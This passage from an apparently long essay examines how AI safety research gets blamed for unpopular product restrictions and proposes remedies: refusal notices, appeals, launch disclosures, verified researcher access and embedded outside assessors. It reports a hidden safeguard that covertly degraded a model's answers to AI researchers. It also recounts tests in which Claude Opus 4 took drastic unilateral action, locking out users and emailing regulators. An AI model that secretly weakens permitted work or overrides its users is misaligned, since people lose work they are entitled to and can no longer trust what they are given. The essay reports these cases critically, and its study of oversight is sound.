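By then, a House committee led by the Republican Jim Jordan had questioned the researchers and demanded their documents, and activists had sued them. Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. Platformer reported that month that the university was winding the Observatory down. Its founding director had left, and Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The university denied that it was dismantling the group because of outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child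 safety would continue.

The Observatory also did work unrelated to elections. In December 2023 it reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. This was AI safety work under almost any definition, and few people in either party would call it censorship. But the political fight over the Observatory's election project weakened the whole organisation.

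The US government then began to use visas against people it accused of censorship. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners the government considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December, Reuters reported that consular officers had instructions to look for past work in areas such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety when reviewing applications for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Officers could refuse applicants they judged to have taken part in censorship.

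Later that month the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and the leaders of organisations that work against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a permanent resident of the United States. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

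The visa instructions matter for AI companies because job titles do not clearly distinguish their work from that of social media companies. Someone who stops a chatbot from producing child abuse material may well have "online safety" on their résumé. That label alone could prompt an investigation, although the officer would still have to find that the applicant had censored protected speech.

Critics who accuse AI safety of censorship also borrow from this earlier dispute. In 2023, critics of the election researchers spoke of a "censorship industrial complex", and two years later Sriram Krishnan attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". Both phrases suggest that separate universities, nonprofits and agencies form a single organisation, so that each is responsible for what the others do.

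### Who deceived, who paid and what repaired trust

The people who bore the costs were often not the ones who had hidden something.

| Case | Who deceived | Who paid | How long it lasted | What may have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccination in Pakistan** | The CIA and the doctor it recruited | Children, health workers and their guards | The clearest fall affected about a year of births, but distrust and violence continued | Endorsements by religious leaders |
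| **Facebook's study** | Facebook, though it claimed consent | Facebook and its academic partners, and to some extent other internet researchers | No good measure | Stricter internal review, with unknown effect |
| **Zurich's study** | The researchers | Members of the forum, then the researchers themselves | No good measure | A warning and a promise of stricter ethics review, with unknown effect |
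| **Election-misinformation research** | Disputed, though Twitter hid some restrictions | Researchers and their universities | At least five years after the 2020 election | Little so far |

Only the Pakistani case includes a measured recovery. The messengers there were people hesitant parents already respected, and the CIA, which had deceived the parents, had not yet promised anything. An apology or a new policy may still be worthwhile, because it makes a repeat less likely. But Anthropic reversed course in June 2026, much faster than the CIA had, and some developers still did not believe its denials in November.

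Of these cases, the backlash against the Zurich study is the easiest to trace to the researchers' own conduct, and a stricter ethics process could plausibly prevent another study like it. The election researchers might have given less cause for suspicion, for example by avoiding links with a federal agency, but opponents could still have misread a published number. The safety field could face both problems at once, because critics can take a justified complaint about a company, such as the one about Anthropic, and apply it to researchers who have never hidden anything from users.

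Trust may also return faster when people can see for themselves that the deception has stopped. A parent in Pakistan could see that a neighbour's children stayed healthy after getting the polio vaccine, but not whether the vaccinator was a spy. A Facebook user cannot see which posts the company has left out, and someone using a language model is in much the same position.

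## Ways to keep safety work distinct in the public's eyes

Users of a language model can't see whether a company has stopped interfering with its answers, so most proposals for protecting the reputation of safety work are meant to give outsiders something to check. The proposals include changing the product or its documentation, changing how researchers speak in public, and bringing outsiders into the company. Several are only months old, and the evidence for them comes mostly from a few episodes.

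### Notices, reasons and appeals

A good visible safeguard notifies the user when it acts, gives a reason and offers a way to object. Anthropic's replacement for the June safeguard gave notice every time and sent developers a reason for each refusal. An appeal would also let people explain their work to a human reviewer, who could lift the block for their account.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of social media platforms. They must give users reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, and most must also run a free complaints system. The law covers users' posts, not chatbots' answers. But platforms have issued billions of these explanations, so an AI company can't easily argue that it has too many users to do the same.

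If a researcher is told only that "This request violates our policies," they have nothing specific to contest, but quoting the offending phrase would help an attacker reword it. A reasonable compromise is to name the category without revealing which phrase triggered the filter, as in "Our filter for large-scale model training flagged this request." Appeals can also fail if the reviewer only runs the same classifier again, or takes a month to respond when the project lasts a week.

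Fable 5's biology filter is the best evidence that openness leads to fixes. The people it blocked knew what to complain about, and Anthropic later retrained it. But Anthropic had known from the start that the filter was too broad, and might have narrowed it without complaints.

### Announcing limits at launch

Developers could list every deliberate restriction in a model's launch post, beside the claims about what the model can do, and explain how users will know when each one applies. This could prevent the uneven disclosure that Nathan Lambert criticised in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*.

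Anthropic announced Fable 5.2's training limit on the launch page, but users still accused the company of sabotage within weeks, partly because screenshots of the June system card were still circulating. A permanent page listing each restriction's start and end dates would have let anyone check whether a screenshot was current, though it would have been less useful to people who thought Anthropic was lying.

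Such a list also contains only what the company recognises as a restriction. If training a model for one purpose happens to make it worse at another, the company may not think to list that effect.

### Different names for different work

Companies could also stop labeling every protective feature "safety." They could call filters that stop a user from harming others *misuse blocking*, call age checks and crisis helplines *user protection*, and keep *alignment research* as a separate term. Someone annoyed by a filter would then have less reason to blame people who study deception in models.

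With narrower names, a company would also have to state whom a feature is for. ChatGPT's router would be labeled "user protection", and Fable 5's biology block would be labeled "misuse blocking". The June safeguard is hard to label because the "misuse" it hindered was building advanced AI models, which is legal and which Anthropic does itself. Anthropic might have seen this problem earlier if it had needed to choose a label.

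Renaming safety work is a cruder way to keep it distinct, and two governments tried it in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

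On 3 June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The British statement about bias and speech was probably more useful than the new name, because it showed people who feared censorship what the institute would not work on. In his statement, Lutnick largely accepted the critics' account of the old institute. A change made on those terms may protect a testing programme from its political opponents, but it leaves everyone who still uses the word "safety" more exposed. Both governments replaced one broad label for a whole institution with another, and neither was trying to separate research from product restrictions.

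The word "safety" has survived in Britain. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, still called the body an "AI safety institute" 19 months after its name changed. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister's written answer of 3 December, promises to put "AI safety at the top of the agenda" when Britain leads the G20, and gets the institute's new name wrong. The American body's new name has at least reached the specialist press. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* used it in April 2026 when reporting the expected appointment of a new director.

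A company can also abuse narrower names, for instance by calling a feature "user protection" when it mainly protects revenue. Technical terms don't stay neutral either. An OpenAI employee had already used "insufficiently aligned" to insult a model that people were mourning.

### Reporting test results so that people don't take them for features

In May 2025 people mistook the result of a safety test for a product decision. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described how the model behaved in extreme scenarios invented by testers. In some, the model's user was doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and an instruction like "act boldly". The model often took drastic action, such as locking the user out of a system or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it tried to report falsified drug-trial data to the US Food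 and Drug Administration.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that a Claude model would contact the press or regulators if it thought someone was doing something egregiously immoral. The post was widely shared but did not mention the unusual test set-up. Many readers thought Anthropic had built a chatbot that would inform on its customers, and some developers called this a betrayal of trust or even illegal. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour "isn't a new Claude feature" and had appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

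Anthropic ran such tests to find behaviour it didn't want. A company that skipped them would have had nothing to publish and avoided the anger, which gives every company a reason to test less or say less.

The readers were partly right, though, because customers can also give a model powerful tools and tell it to act boldly. The system card advised caution with such instructions. The developer Theo Browne soon built a test called SnitchBench, and models from several companies behaved similarly in it. So whistleblowing was a real risk in some deployed agents, although Anthropic had not designed the behavior.

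Researchers can reduce the confusion by putting the test conditions in the same sentence as the result, because people share sentences and screenshots far more often than reports. Bowman might have written, "In an invented test, with access to email and instructions to act boldly, Claude reported fraud to regulators, which we don't want it to do." A second sentence could tell customers which instructions to avoid. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published notes on the trade-offs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings.

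Careful wording may attract fewer readers. A video about an experiment on chatbot blackmail drew few viewers until its maker put "murder" in the title. Safety groups that use such titles for publicity will find it harder to complain when the public misreads a test.

### Verified access for outside researchers

Lambert proposed exempting vetted academics and nonprofit researchers from the safeguards because, he argued, science advances when independent people test one another's ideas, and this can't happen "only within a monolith". The vetting would be similar to the identity checks that banks call "know your customer".

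Anthropic already vetted the partners who could use Mythos 5. A similar programme for AI researchers would help many of the people who were angriest in June.

Somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher. A professor at a well-known university will qualify easily, but a student or an unpaid open-source developer may not. If Anthropic decides, it gains the kind of power over other people's work that Jeremy Howard objected to in June, and researchers who need its approval every year may hesitate to criticise it. An outside panel with published criteria would reduce both problems.

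Outsiders could also gain verified access. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. A university department is unlikely to guard its keys better than an organisation that specialises in evaluating AI. The developers a safeguard is meant to stop would have a strong reason to steal a key or recruit someone who had one. Limiting how long and how much each key can be used would contain the damage, and a student studying a small model needs far less time and usage than a company training a large one.

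### Assessors inside the company

Companies have let outsiders test their models for years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that looking at a nearly finished model is not enough, because a model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it and many risks depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants outside assessors to have the same access as employees.

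On 15 October 2026, Anthropic moved toward independent review of its safety work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to that work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Independent assessors would see that material and publish their conclusions. Under the arrangement, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

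A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details come partly from the groups' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes others.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
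|---|---|---|
| **METR, at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can remove material in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified. |
| **Apollo Research, at OpenAI** | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, studied by six people over four months | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
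| **Transluce, at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public material. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
| **METR, at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for a delay. |
| **Goodfire, at OpenAI** | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. |

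The first results from Anthropic came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, not only the set categories it had described in October. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

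METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which it probably wouldn't have done if it existed only to flatter the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

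The missing evidence soon caused a dispute with British politicians. The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked for the complete report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title that day, wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

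Anthropic had given a similar reason for the June safeguard. Slowing down other developers can serve both safety and profit, so a secret kept for that reason will look self-interested even when an independent assessor has seen it. Giving the committee a confidential copy would have been an easy way to reduce that suspicion.

Some critics doubt that the assessors are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks accounting rules would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners get their authority from the law.

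Recent events partly support Gyges. According to Ruberry, Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. White wrote in December that Anthropic valued its work with the institute, but the refusal shows that the company can decline a test.

Money is less of a problem for METR. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies have provided access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, though it still needs their permission. Anthropic does pay another assessor, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced this, Anthropic admitted that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

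A good assessment requires more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also wants expert assessors and repeatable tests. Repeatable tests are especially valuable when a company has removed the evidence, because readers then have to take less on trust.

Most of these assessments deal with dangerous models, while the users who complained in June and November wanted to know whether Anthropic was weakening their answers. Gyges quotes a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to have assessors verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. In that role, METR could check Anthropic's statement that it no longer degrades answers about AI research. Publishing a simple finding on this might increase programmers' trust more than a long report on catastrophic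 risk would.

### Criticism from within the field

People are less likely to treat a company as typical of the safety field if safety researchers promptly say the company is wrong. OpenAI announced its assessors on a Monday in November. By Wednesday, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had reported that many researchers thought the programme fell far short of Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access".

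Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

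Transluce had more to lose than a rival would by criticizing OpenAI, because OpenAI decides how much access it gets. It still wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it promised to report what it had asked for and what OpenAI had refused. Its criticism is therefore better evidence of independence than a rival's, since a rival gains from criticizing OpenAI.

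But this episode would not reassure everyone, because the researchers were asking for more scrutiny of models. A programmer angry about filters might conclude only that safety people always want more control. To distinguish their field from measures like the June safeguard, researchers would have to defend users' interest in honest answers, even if they agreed with the company about the danger. Some did so in June, and Anthropic reversed its policy within two days. Almost everyone else objected too, so nobody can tell how much the safety researchers contributed.

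Criticising a company publicly is also risky for its employees. When Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI's subpoenas, he thought he might be risking his career. If only outsiders can speak safely, the public will hear little from the safety staff who know most about a product.

### The case against a sharp separation

All of these strategies assume that safety work really is distinct from the features that anger people. A critic could answer that company safety teams build many of those features. Filters and classifiers count as safety work under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. Safety work and the unpopular features also share some of the same research. Anthropic published work on using steering vectors to control bad traits in models, and less than a year later it listed steering vectors among the possible methods for secretly weakening Fable 5.

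On this view, separating safety work from product design is also self-serving, because safety researchers take credit when a filter stops someone from making a weapon but call it a product decision when another filter causes outrage. New names and assessors could become another shared label that hides bad conduct, as the Responsible Care program may have done for chemical companies. The outside groups are also not fully independent. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

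This objection is largely right about company teams. If Anthropic's safety staff proposed or built the hidden safeguard, people in the safety field made that mistake, and it would be false to claim that the safeguard wasn't safety work. The objection is much weaker against a university researcher who had no say in the decision, because working in the same field or having invented a technique does not make someone responsible for every use of it.

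Responsibility for a decision is a better dividing line than subject or job title. An honest statement from the field might read: "A safety team at this company did this, we think it was wrong, and we had no part in it." People who say this give up the claim that safety work is always benign, but they will be able to defend the statement when a journalist questions it. Those who took part in the decision can't say it and should explain their reasons instead.

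### A checklist for launching one restricted capability

Suppose a company is about to release a coding model that will handle 10 million requests a day. It wants to limit the model's help with pretraining large language models, because it fears that reckless developers will use it. About 0.03% of requests, or 3,000 a day, are for such help.

1. **Write down who benefits.** The company drafts a plain statement: "We are limiting this to slow unsafe AI development. The limit also makes it harder to compete with us." If it would be embarrassed to publish the second sentence, it should reconsider the limit.

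2. **Measure the mistakes.** In tests, the classifier catches 90% of the target requests, which is 2,700 a day. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 a day, so 79% of its flags are mistakes. The company decides that no more than half may be. To meet that standard while still catching 90%, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 3,700.

3. **Hire people to hear appeals.** The improved classifier flags about 5,400 requests a day. If 5% lead to an appeal, that is 270 appeals. A reviewer who can handle 60 a day will need four colleagues. If the company won't pay for five reviewers, it should restrict less.

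4. **Put a notice on every affected answer.** The notice names the category, identifies the weaker model that answered, and links to the appeal form. Software that uses the model receives the same information in a form it can read.

5. **Announce the limit in the launch post.** The post uses the same description as the system card and gives examples of work that the limit does and does not cover. A student training a small model should be able to tell which side they are on.

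6. **Open verified access on the same day.** An outside panel decides who qualifies, under published criteria that don't require a university post. It answers within a week and gives reasons when it refuses.

7. **Let an assessor look for hidden changes.** The assessor draws a random sample of answers that carried no notice and checks the company's records for any undisclosed intervention. If it finds none in *n* answers, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. A sample of 10,000 would bring that limit down to 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its June safeguard to affect. The assessor should take an extra sample from customers who do AI research, because a safeguard aimed at a few organisations could easily escape a general one.

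8. **Prepare the statement for critics.** Before launch, the company asks safety researchers outside it to read the policy, and lets them publish their objections. It does not describe them as supporters unless they agree.

9. **Set a date to review the limit.** After 60 days the company publishes the number of flags, appeals and reversals, and either renews the limit or ends it. If it ends the limit, it keeps the old description online with the end date at the top, so that anyone who finds a screenshot can see that the policy is no longer in force.
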